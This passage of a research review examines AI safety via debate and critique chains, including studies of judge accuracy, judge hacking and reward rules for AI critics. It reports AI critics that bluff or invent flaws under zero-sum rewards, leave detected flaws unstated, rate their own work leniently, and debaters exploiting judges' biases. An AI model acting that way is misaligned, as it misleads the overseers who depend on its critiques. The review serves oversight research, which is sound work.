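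The researchers extended the method to judgments that vary from person to person. In their example, an AI model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and must exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw. For each study, the model estimates the probability that a person would see such a flaw. The opponent may stop the review at any estimate, and the judge then asks human raters about that study alone. If the model estimated 75%, the judge rules for it if roughly 75% of the raters see a flaw. The judge needs more raters when small errors in the estimates could change the conclusion.

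To achieve these savings, the method is limited to work that people could have checked by reading the full record with enough time, whereas the original debate also covers exponentially long calculations that nobody could write down. The method avoids obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that no participant can locate, but only within this narrower class of problems.

### Sampling when the opponent cannot find the error

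Li and colleagues relax a different requirement by not assuming that the opponent knows which part of an argument is false. Suppose Alice says that a statistical assumption is sound because a majority of 99 papers are correct and support it, and she claims that 66 do. If there is no such majority, at most 49 papers qualify, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob, her opponent, can check one of the 66 at random and will find a false claim at least a quarter of the time.

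The debate then continues on the chosen paper, which Alice has to break into smaller claims. With three such levels, the full tree has 99³, or 970,299, claims at the bottom. A single random path has at least a 1-in-64 chance of ending at a false claim, so 300 repetitions would catch a false conclusion about 99% of the time.

Sampling works here because Alice's conclusion still holds if she is wrong about a few papers. If she claimed that exactly 50 of the 99 qualified, one mistake would overturn the majority and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol lets him win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with ρ, which is about 4 for the claim of 66 papers, and bound the chance of catching a lie over d levels by 1/ρᵈ. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it has access only to human judgments and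 not to how people reach them.

Sampling works poorly on the order total. Both subtotals have to be correct at every turn, so ρ is 2 and four levels give the same 1-in-16 chance as before. An opponent who cannot tell which bill is wrong needs an argument with some redundancy, which a total lacks.

### How much the judge has to read

Even a debate with a simple final question might leave the judge with a long transcript. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted how many bits of the question and transcript a judge has to inspect. They break a calculation into logic gates, simple operations that each turn two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob either accepts her work or gives the number of a gate he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's number, the gate's two inputs and its output.

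Naming one of 1,024 gates takes 10 bits, so the judge reads 13 in total. Under the researchers' bound, a calculation with s gates requires at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, so doubling its size adds only one bit, and a calculation with a billion gates would need at most 33. The researchers also proved that debates can settle every problem in PSPACE with a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's size. They estimate around 20 bits for a question of a million bits.

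A judge can't do much better than this. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each based on the ones already read, can reach fewer than 2ᵏ different positions. So if any of n bits in the question might change the answer, the judge has to read at least about log₂(n) bits. Choosing positions at random lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

The count leaves out some work. Alice may have to write a transcript as long as the entire calculation, and a person may need far more context to assess a sentence in a contract than to check a logic gate. The proof also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The researchers leave open whether real language models would show the same savings.

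The judge can safely ignore the rest of Alice's work only because Bob wants to find a mistake in it. If Bob wanted Alice to win, he could point to a correct gate every time, and the judge would learn nothing about the other gates from those 13 bits.

### Questioning a single speaker

A judge can also avoid the collapse without an opponent, by asking random questions. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE by questioning a single untrusted speaker this way, because the speaker cannot prepare a lie that fits every question the judge might ask. In a critique chain with a shared aim, the judge cannot test the speakers like this because it only reads their finished statements.

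The theorem's method needs an exact mathematical description of the task. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that it fails when the task depends on human judgments that nobody can write as a program. Debate still works in such cases because the opponent narrows the dispute to a step that the judge can ask a person about.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, found conditions under which a single speaker is enough even when the task depends on human judgments. They were concerned that debate needs two models of equal ability, at least one of them truthful. Their main condition is that the result stays the same if a small fraction of the human judgments change, which lets the judge spot-check the speaker's work. One of their protocols needs a number of human judgments inversely proportional to this fraction, and its guarantee holds only against speakers with limited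 computing power.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) makes these protocols more efficient by rewinding the speaker to an earlier point in the exchange and asking it a different question. No such method works for every task. If the result depends on every human judgment being right, a judge who hears only one speaker has to check all of them.

### Learning to play well

All these guarantees establish only that certain strategies exist, and training may not find them. Lechner and colleagues studied agents that start without knowing how the judge decides and have to learn from its verdicts. In one case they constructed, opposed agents that each follow a strategy limiting their worst-case losses can get half of all answers wrong, however long they train. Agents that cooperate to learn the truth make at most one mistake in the same case.

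This doesn't help a chain whose speakers all want the same verdict, because the cooperating agents want to learn the right answer even when a wrong one would win the judge's approval. The verdict is the only feedback in training, so developers would need some other way to make models want the right answer.

A wrong verdict from the judge can also cause several mistakes by the agents. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels need not cause many more than k extra mistakes in the long run. Lechner and colleagues proved that for any d above 1, there are debate tasks where agents make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to d times k, even when the agents cooperate. A protocol that gives the judge an easier final question could therefore prevent more mistakes in training than the number of verdicts it corrects.

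## Which final decision is easier for the judge

At the end of a critique chain, the judge decides whether the last critique holds and then what that means for the answer. In the dispute over tax on the invoice, the last critique is that the supplier's terms apply the tax to the discounted price, which the judge can confirm by reading one line of the terms. The defence of $50 therefore fails, the original objection stands, and the bill is wrong. When the last critique defends the answer, as in the dispute over whether the discount starts at 40 or 50 units, the judge can rule on it without having checked the rest of the bill.

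In a debate, the judge decides which side is right, for instance whether the customer owes $1,010 or $1,005. This is a bigger question because it may require weighing arguments about the discount, the tax and the shipping together. But the ruling also settles whether the answer is right, so the judge doesn't have to work out what follows from it.

Irving and colleagues proposed strict rules under which debaters would narrow their dispute to a question as small as the one that ends a chain. Most experimenters have used looser rules for both methods. Judges of debates usually read a whole transcript, and every critic in the chains of Wen and colleagues answers the whole question again. The results therefore show how much critiques and debates help people decide, but not how much a smaller final question helps.

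### Why later critiques might be easier to judge

Wen and colleagues start from the common view that checking a piece of work is easier than producing it. A critique is also a piece of work, so checking one should be easier than writing one. The same reasoning applies to a critique of a critique, and so on up the chain. In their example, someone reviewing a complex mathematical proof has to find the steps that matter, whereas someone reviewing a critique of the proof can start from the steps the critic picked out.

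The researchers suggest that later critics can focus on general principles of evaluation instead of details, and build on earlier analysis. Later critics also compare two pieces of work, and the researchers cite psychological studies in which people often judged better when comparing two things than when rating one on its own.

The argument has a gap because it compares checking a critique with writing one. A judge needs the critique to be easier to check than the answer, which isn't always true. For example, a critic might object that a regional exemption lowers the tax on the invoice to $40. Checking this objection means reading tax law, while anyone can recalculate the bill from the supplier's terms in a minute.

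### People judging critiques by other people

Wen and colleagues recruited 32 graduates, most of whom had worked full-time as data annotators. They prepared five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions: an English reading test for Chinese university students, mathematics and Chinese reading from the national university entrance exam, questions from the civil service exam, and visual puzzles. They assigned participants at random to different levels of the chain, so the same person might answer one question and critique other people's work on another. Each task had a 20-minute limit.

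The researchers also calculated how well a majority vote among answers, or among critiques, would do with the same total effort as a second-level critique, which takes five pieces of work. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Answers | Critiques | Second-level critiques | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
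| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 77.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 84.9 |

Accuracy rose at each level on all five tasks. The researchers tried a third level on two of them, and accuracy rose again, to 93.8% in mathematics and 67.2% in English reading. The last increase in mathematics, from 90.6%, was a difference of two questions out of 64.

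Critics have a much smaller lead over voting than over single answers. In mathematics, second-level critics beat single answers by 24 points but beat a vote among five answers by only 9. On the visual puzzles, they beat the same kind of vote by the equivalent of one question, and in Chinese reading, a vote among critiques matched them. At the third level in mathematics, critics reached 93.8%, compared with 91.2% for the best vote at equal effort.

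But the critics did more than count earlier opinions. Second-level critics in mathematics scored 90.6%, and would have scored 81.3% if they had followed the majority of the answers and critiques they saw.

Time and confidence are also evidence of whether the decision became easier. In Chinese reading, the average time fell from 17.8 minutes for an answer to 10.3 minutes for a second-level critique. In mathematics, it hardly changed, from 14.6 minutes for an answer to 14.1 for a third-level critique, although the later critics had much more to read. Average confidence in mathematics rose from 3.2 to 4.0 on a five-point scale. These figures fit the hypothesis, but people who relied on earlier work without rechecking it would also finish quickly and feel confident.

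The extra reading also matters because the votes control for total effort but not for how much the final judge can read. A third-level critic sees two answers and four critiques, whereas the person answering the question sees no earlier work. Nobody in the experiment read six independent answers before deciding, so it is unclear whether critiques help more than the same amount of extra worked solutions would.

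All the participants were also trying to be right, whereas debaters often have to defend an answer they believe is false, and the study included no debates. The results therefore show that people can improve on honest colleagues' work, which is easier than seeing through a misleading critique.

### People judging chains written by AI

Wen and colleagues then tested whether people could oversee models better than them at the task. They used the last two, and hardest, multiple-choice questions from university entrance exams in mathematics, and a reading test for students majoring in English. A small (7B) and a large (72B) version of the language model Qwen2.5 wrote the answers and the earlier critiques. A person then compared the final pair and chose an answer. The researchers removed questions that a model always got right or always got wrong.

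The table shows how often people chose correctly and, in brackets, how often the model was correct in the work they were comparing.

| Task and model | People unaided | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, small | 43.8 | 53.1 (46.1) | 56.3 (47.7) | 54.7 (50.8) |
| Mathematics, large | 43.8 | 68.8 (63.3) | 70.3 (61.7) | 65.6 (64.1) |
| English, small | 34.4 | 59.4 (52.3) | 67.2 (61.7) | 64.1 (64.8) |
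| English, large | 34.4 | 67.2 (65.6) | 64.1 (65.6) | 71.9 (68.0) |

People did far better with the models' help than alone, but much of that gain came just from reading better answers than their own. Comparing each result with the figure in brackets is more informative. At the first and second levels, people beat the model by 5 to 9 points in six of the eight cases. At the third level, their best lead was 4 points, and in one case they did slightly worse than if they had copied the model.

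In three of the four settings, people were also less accurate at the third level than at the second. The drops were small, between 1.6 and 4.7 points, and could be due to chance, but so could the rise in the fourth setting. Participants' confidence barely changed between the two levels, so it was a poor indicator of the drops in accuracy. The evidence that each further level is easier therefore comes mainly from two tasks in which people wrote the whole chain. For chains written by AI, there is reasonable evidence for two levels of critique but little for a third.

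### Models judging models

When AI models filled every role, critiques at any level mostly did not improve on the first answers. Wen and colleagues found small gains on harder questions, those where the model's first answers were right less than 70% of the time. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy rose from 31.7% to 34.6% with one critique and 35.9% at the third level. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the first critique raised the model's accuracy from 25.7% to 39.6%, but further levels added nothing. Choosing questions because the first answers scored badly may exaggerate the improvement.

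The researchers also sorted the cases by whether the two pieces of work that a critic compared were right. When both were right, Qwen2.5 14B answered correctly at least 97% of the time. When only one was right, it answered correctly 52% to 56% of the time, depending on the level, which is little better than chance. When both were wrong, it answered correctly at most 1.6% of the time at any level.

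Another model, Gemma 2 9B, was more likely at higher levels to accept an answer that both its inputs agreed on. Its accuracy rose from 64.3% at the first level to 92.8% at the third when both inputs were right, and fell from 13.6% to 2.7% when both were wrong. Adding levels to such a chain mostly makes the model more likely to accept whatever the earlier critics agreed on. Both models are small and date from 2024, and current ones may do better.

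### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

Early experiments found clearer benefits from debate, but mainly when the judge lacked information that the debaters had. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the judges, who had not read the story under discussion, chose the right answer in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies. The researchers estimated that the best possible score was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or contained mistakes. Debates also averaged fewer rounds than consultancies (2.7 against 4.0).

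The judges agreed that consultancies felt considerably harder to judge than debates, because they couldn't tell whether the consultant was lying or withholding something in the story. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent could supply that evidence, but the judge still had to notice it. In 38% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 25% the judge had ended the debate after a single round.

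Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 offered little new evidence and was poor at defending wrong answers, so a lone consultant misled judges less.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used stronger AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* and found an advantage for debate. Human judges who had not read the story scored 60% unaided, 78% after consultancies and 88% after debates. AI judges scored 48%, 54% and 76%. AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did.

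The AI judges may have scored poorly with consultants partly because they accepted the consultants' answers too readily. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the AI judge accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. Half of the consultants argue for the wrong answer, so a judge that always accepted their answers would be right only half the time. The speaker's team later trained a better-calibrated judge, whose confidence matched its accuracy more closely, and still found that judges did better as debaters improved.

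Human judges' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. Keeping only verdicts with at least 75% confidence would have retained 65% of the questions, with 94% accuracy. But the judges depended on a tool that verified quotations from the story. The researchers warn that without it, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge couldn't tell.

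Kenton and colleagues tested whether the benefit extends beyond questions about a text hidden from the judge. They used nine tasks, with 128 questions each, and AI judges that were mostly weaker than the debaters. When the judge could not see the source text, all but the weakest judge were more accurate with debate than when answering alone. Giving the judge the text worked even better. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, debate made it less accurate.

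These results suggest that debate helped largely by bringing facts to the judge. Someone checking the invoice with the supplier's terms at hand already has the facts and needs help to see where to look. The experiments with hidden stories give only weak evidence about that kind of help.

On tasks without a hidden text, Kenton and colleagues found that debate still helped judges reject wrong answers. In open debate, one debater defends the answer the model would have chosen, and judges rejected wrong choices much more often than in open consultancy. The judges also rejected right choices somewhat more often. Since the models usually chose correctly, overall accuracy was no better, and sometimes worse. A developer who wants to avoid rewarding wrong answers might still prefer open debate.

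### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tests debate on factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already have opinions to defend, unlike a made-up story they know nothing about. The researchers recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views of the pandemic and half sceptical of them. GPT-4o argued either both sides in a debate or one side as a consultant, citing reference sources. Each session had three rounds, in which the judge could ask questions. The researchers analysed 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions.

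Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Most of the difference came from judges with mainstream views, who were 71.1% accurate after debates and 55.9% accurate after consultancies. Among sceptical judges, the figures were 69.0% and 64.3%, a gap that could be due to chance.

Much of debate's benefit came from helping judges keep initial answers that were correct. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates but in 22.9% of consultancies. When a consultant argued against a correct initial answer, these judges kept it only 39.5% of the time. Judges were overconfident with both methods, though less so after debates.

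A judge may also have an opinion about the AI system, and usually expects a capable model to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told 192 people that a model was correct most of the time but not always. Each participant then answered four difficult questions with the model's help, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of the constructed language Lojban. The model on its own answered three of the four correctly. Half the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both possible answers, in effect a debate with one turn each.

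Participants' final answers were 71% correct, so they would have done better to accept the model's answer every time. Reading both arguments gave no significant overall gain (73% against 69%). It did help when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that analysis. Participants who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer, whether or not it was right. Their stated probabilities were also less accurate overall, so reading both sides did not clearly help them judge how confident to be.

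This matters for critique chains too, because the judge knows which answer the model gave and may find a defence of it more credible than an attack only because they trust the model. A debate between two answers could hide which one the model would give, but a chain has to start from the model's answer.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments with 507 human judges. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Each judged only one debate,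 so nobody could learn from an earlier one.

In the basic debate condition, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve with consultancy, where it was 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The improvement with debate partly reflects the low starting point, since judges who guessed at random after the debate would have risen to about 50%. After the sessions, the debate group was about 9 points more accurate than the consultancy group, but its judges were still wrong more than four times in ten.

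Combining several judges helped more. A confidence-weighted vote among people who had each read the debate was right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% for the same kind of vote before they read it. Discussing the debate with other people before deciding did not make judges more accurate. Confident judges were also more reliable, as in the study by Khan and colleagues. Across the debate and group discussion conditions, accuracy was 61.3% for all verdicts and 74.0% for those given with confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

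### Weaker models as judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges. The table shows how accurate the judges were before and after the debate when the researchers had not planted a belief in their prompt.

| Judge | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
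| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only GPT-5.2's rise in accuracy and Gemma 3 4B's fall were statistically significant. Most of the facts were probably in the models' training data, so a debate could add little new information and could lead them to change a right answer to a wrong one. Even after the debate, most of the models were more accurate than the human judges.

The researchers therefore also planted true or false beliefs in the models' prompts to imitate people with prior opinions. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to hold its planted belief more firmly. Its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when the belief was false and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it was true. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and its accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% when it started with a false belief. The researchers instructed the models both to hold a view and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough,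 so these results may reflect how models follow conflicting instructions as much as how well they judge.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. This would explain why AI judges gained 28 points over answering unaided when Khan and colleagues hid the story from them, but gained little when they already knew the subject. It would also explain why people who knew little about supersonic airliners improved. Carro and colleagues call this explanation plausible but did not test it directly.

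Rahman and colleagues were more optimistic about AI judges. Models prompted to imitate particular people, including their backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19, were right 78.5% of the time after debates. The same model without a persona was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as the human judges. Together, the two studies suggest that the choice of judge can matter as much as the choice between debate and consultancy. A developer using an AI judge for a critique chain would have to test that particular judge on the kind of question it will decide.

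Adding more AI judges does not reliably solve the problem. When Carro and colleagues had panels of identical models discuss a debate, minority judges often switched to the majority's answer. In panels of three, they dropped a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one only 17.7% of the time. Panels of different models with different personas showed the opposite pattern, but the researchers could not tell whether the mix of models or the mix of personas was responsible.

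### Arguments that exploit the judge's biases

A judge can also respond to how a debater argues instead of to the evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with debates about four detective stories, in which one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to make them longer, fill them with jargon, add logical fallacies, or exploit anchoring, people's tendency to give too much weight to what they hear first. They left the other side's arguments unchanged and applied each technique sometimes to the true accusation and sometimes to the false one.

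Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so the average may overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric. But the debaters followed fixed instructions and did not adapt to the judge, and a model that learned from many verdicts might find more effective rhetoric.

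Only 30% of the judges who saw a rewritten debate correctly identified which side had used the technique. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. That doesn't prove that telling judges to look for physical evidence would help, since the judges who cited it may have been more careful readers.

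Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. But the order was fixed for each story, and that debater spoke first in only two of the four, so those two mysteries may have been easier. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between debates in which the two sides wrote at the same time and debates in which one could answer the other. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether the last critic in a chain has an unfair advantage with human judges.

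Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting a judge's mistakes instead of by being right. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata showing that a dishonest debater could win this way if a judge's errors are systematic. The danger applies equally to critique chains, where a long critique full of technical terms could sway the judge. A smaller final question might offer some protection, because rhetoric is less likely to affect the verdict if the judge only has to look up one line of the supplier's terms. Liu and colleagues asked judges to weigh a whole case, so their study doesn't test this.

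### Comparing results from separate studies

Third-level critics scored 93.8% in mathematics in Wen and colleagues' experiment, and human judges of debates scored 88% in Khan and colleagues' experiment. These figures don't show that chains lead to better decisions, because the experiments differed in two ways. Participants could often answer the mathematics questions unaided, while the debate judges had never seen the story they were asked about. The critics also worked from honest attempts, while one debater in every debate defended a wrong answer.

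The improvements aren't comparable either, because the researchers measured them against different baselines. Wen and colleagues compared their chains with a majority vote at equal effort, which is a demanding standard. The debate studies mostly compared debate with consultancy, where half the advice was wrong by design.

Comparisons within each study are more reliable. People made better decisions after hearing two opposed advocates than after hearing one, both about stories hidden from them and about claims on which they already had opinions. People also improved on answers by reading critiques of them, at least up to the second level of critique. Neither finding shows which method makes the decision easier. The best evidence about ease favours both methods. People spent no more time on later critiques, although they had more to read, and judges in the study by Michael and colleagues found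 debates easier than consultancies.

In a direct test, the same models would write a critique chain and a debate of equal length about each of a set of answers, some right and some wrong. Judges randomly assigned to read one or the other would decide whether to accept each answer, and researchers would record their accuracy, time and confidence. A third group would read extra worked solutions of the same length, to show how much of any benefit comes from having more to read. Researchers would also need to separate the cases in which a judge settled the last dispute correctly but misjudged the answer, because an easy final question may have misled the judge in those cases.

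## What rewards do to a critic's honesty

An easy final question can't help the judge with a flaw that no critic has raised, such as the tax error in the invoice chain. Whether a critic raises a flaw depends partly on the reward for doing so.

### Three reward rules

Suppose a critic reads a bill and can make one statement about it. Developers might use any of these rules:

- No reward: they prompt a model to criticise the bill, and the model gains or loses nothing by what it writes.
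- Local reward: the critic earns a point if the critic at the next level finds its statement valid.
- Zero-sum reward: the critic takes a point from the proposer if the judge rejects the bill, and gives one up if the judge accepts it.

A selfish critic does whatever earns it the most reward. A model need not start out selfish, but training makes rewarded behaviour more common, so we can see what each rule encourages by asking what a selfish critic would do. The table covers a correct bill, the bill with the wrong tax, and a bill that has the right total but misspells "shipping".

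| Reward | Correct bill ($1,005) | Wrong bill ($1,010) | Right total, one misspelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Follows its prompt, and may invent a flaw if told to find one | May mention the tax or leave it out | May mention the misspelling or leave it out |
| Local | Looks for any true complaint, and bluffs if there is none | Reports whichever flaw is easiest to confirm | Reports the misspelling and earns the full point |
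| Zero-sum | Claims an error anyway | Reports the tax error, unless a false claim would be more persuasive | Exaggerates the misspelling or invents a larger error |

Some made-up chances show how the two rewards differ. Here the wrong bill also contains the misspelling.

| Bill | Critic's statement | Chance the next critic finds it valid | Chance the judge rejects the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The tax should be $45 | 80% | 80% |
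| Wrong | "Shipping" is misspelt | 95% | 5% |
| Correct | The discount starts at 50 units | 10% | 10% |
| Correct | Nothing | 0% | 2% |

When the bill is wrong, a critic does better under the local rule by pointing out the misspelling, because anyone can confirm it at a glance. Under the zero-sum rule, the critic does better by pointing out the tax error, because a misspelling rarely changes the verdict. When the bill is correct, the critic does better under both rules by making the false claim about the discount than by staying silent.

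### True complaints that don't matter

A penalty can stop a critic from bluffing under the local rule. If a critic gains one point when its critique passes, which happens with probability p, and loses c points when it fails, its expected score is p − (1 − p)c. With p at 10%, the critic does better by staying silent if c is above 1/9. If the next critic were easier to fool and p rose to 50%, c would have to be above 1. But a penalty that large would also silence a critic that had found a real but subtle error and expected only a 30% chance of convincing the next critic.

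The penalty does nothing about the misspelling, which is a valid complaint. To discourage irrelevant complaints, the reward also has to depend on what the critic left out. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, built a scoring method that does this. They split a critique into single points and calculate its precision, the share of its points that are true. They then compare it with a reference critique and calculate its recall, the share of the reference's points that it covers. The overall score, known as F1, is

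2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference critique of the $1,010 bill makes two points, that the tax is wrong and that the total is therefore $5 too high. A critique that mentions only the misspelling has 100% precision, 0% recall and an overall score of 0. A critique that makes both points and adds the false claim about the discount has 67% precision, 100% recall and an overall score of 0.8.

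GPT-4 could apply these tests about as well as a person. It matched the researchers' human labels on 85% to 89% of individual points, compared with 85% to 90% for a person who had not helped to write the labels. The reference critique, which GPT-4 also wrote, is harder to supply, because anyone who could write a complete critique of a hard answer would not need a critic. The score also counts every point equally, so the misspelling would count as much as the tax if the reference listed both.

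### Bluffing against a correct answer

Under the zero-sum rule, a critic loses a point whether it stays silent or invents an error that fails to convince the judge. It therefore has nothing to lose by inventing an error when the bill is correct. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found that a critic trained with such a reward rarely conceded, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions.

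The original debate proposal avoids some of this because neither agent has to attack. Irving and colleagues stressed that their game has no player whose job is to fool the judge. The second agent could also answer $1,005 and try to win with the more useful explanation. A critic whose reward depends on the judge rejecting the bill can't do this.

The zero-sum rule can also reward trivial complaints if the judge is deciding the wrong question. If one exposed flaw is enough to lose, as Irving and colleagues wanted, a debater defending a correct total could lose over a misspelling on the bill. So the judge needs to know whether to decide what the customer owes or whether every word on the bill is correct. For arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence, Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point. An opponent could then win by attacking a weak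 point only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it.

Bluffing matters less when the judge can easily check a claim. A judge with the supplier's terms can dismiss the 50-unit threshold in seconds, so the critic gains nothing by claiming it. If the critic raises a false objection to a long proof, the judge might never discover that it's false, and training would reward the critic for making more objections like it.

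### Flaws a model detects but does not state

A critic without a reward has no reason to bluff, but it also has no reason to mention every flaw it notices. Saunders and colleagues tested whether models that had learned by imitating human examples leave out flaws in this way. They had a model write two answers to the same question, then chose between them in two ways. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each answer contained a flaw. The second used the model's written critique of each answer, with people judging whether the alleged flaw was real and how serious it was. If the estimates lead to better choices than the critiques do, the model can tell that an answer is poor without giving people a convincing reason.

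The critiques did worse than the estimates on summaries of passages and on a logic puzzle in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that every condition holds. They did better on adding six-digit numbers and on reading comprehension questions. With summaries, the gap between critiques and estimates was about the same for larger models as for smaller ones.

The gap doesn't prove that a model detected a particular flaw and failed to report it. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognise a careless writer's style and guess that the summary is poor without having found anything wrong. The critiques also had an advantage because a model could suggest a flaw it was unsure about and leave people to decide whether it was real. These models date from 2022 and were trained without reinforcement learning, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current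 models.

A reward gives a critic a reason to report a flaw it has detected, but only if it can put the flaw into words. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that their approach does not address flaws a model cannot explain. Rewards can also affect which flaws a critic mentions. Even without any reward, the models in their study helped people find more minor, major and critical flaws, with the largest increase in minor ones.

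### A second checker for invented flaws

The maths verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 shows what can happen when developers reward a critic only for its verdict. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, had a model write proofs, and asked experts to score a sample of them as 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier's reward for its own score of a proof was

1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

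This reward ignored whether the alleged problems were real, so the researchers added the meta-verifier to check the reasons behind each score. They trained it on experts' grades for some of the verifier's analyses. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating and by a factor for following the required format.

Multiplying the rewards prevents the verifier from making up for a false reason with a correct score. If it invents a flaw and the meta-verifier rates that 0, it earns no reward. It also earns no reward for claiming that a correct proof is wrong, because the reward for a score of 0 is itself 0 when the expert gave 1. Trivial complaints earn no reward either, since a minor error cannot justify a score of 0.

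Rewards from the meta-verifier raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. Better analyses are still useful to a judge who has to act on the reasons in them. But the meta-verifier also measured the improvement, so some of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly.

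This reward differs from both the local and the zero-sum rules because it depends on an expert's score for the proof. Such scores are often unavailable for work that people cannot check. Shao and colleagues later automated the scoring. They ran many analyses of each new proof and had the meta-verifier check every analysis that reported a problem. If enough analyses giving the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If no reported problem held up, the proof received a 1, so a proof with a flaw that every analysis missed would also receive a 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human scoring entirely, and the researchers report that its scores agreed well with expert judgments.

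### When one model writes every level

Shao and colleagues trained the verifier on the meta-verifier's task as well, so one model can do both jobs. But a model may judge its own work less strictly than someone else's. When they asked their proof-writing model to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

Another reward changed this. The proof counted for 76% of the total and the model's assessment of it for 24%. If the verifier scored a proof 0, the model could still earn 0.24 by admitting the failure and correctly explaining it, but it earned nothing if it called the proof perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment could earn 1, so the model still gained most by getting the proof right. After training, the model could usually identify the real problems in proofs it had failed to complete.

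Models can also be more lenient towards work they identify as their own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that language models rate such actions as safer and more correct than identical actions described neutrally. Coding agents that review their own changes may therefore approve too many of them. Removing the author's name might not solve the problem, because the effect seems to come partly from models recognising their own answers.

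A blind spot is a different problem, because the critic fails to detect the error. If a model misreads the supplier's terms and taxes the full $1,000, a copy of it may misread them the same way. Suppose each critic has a 20% chance of missing the tax error. Two critics would both miss it 4% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but 20% of the time if they had exactly the same blind spot. Adding more levels of critique from the same model wouldn't lower that figure.

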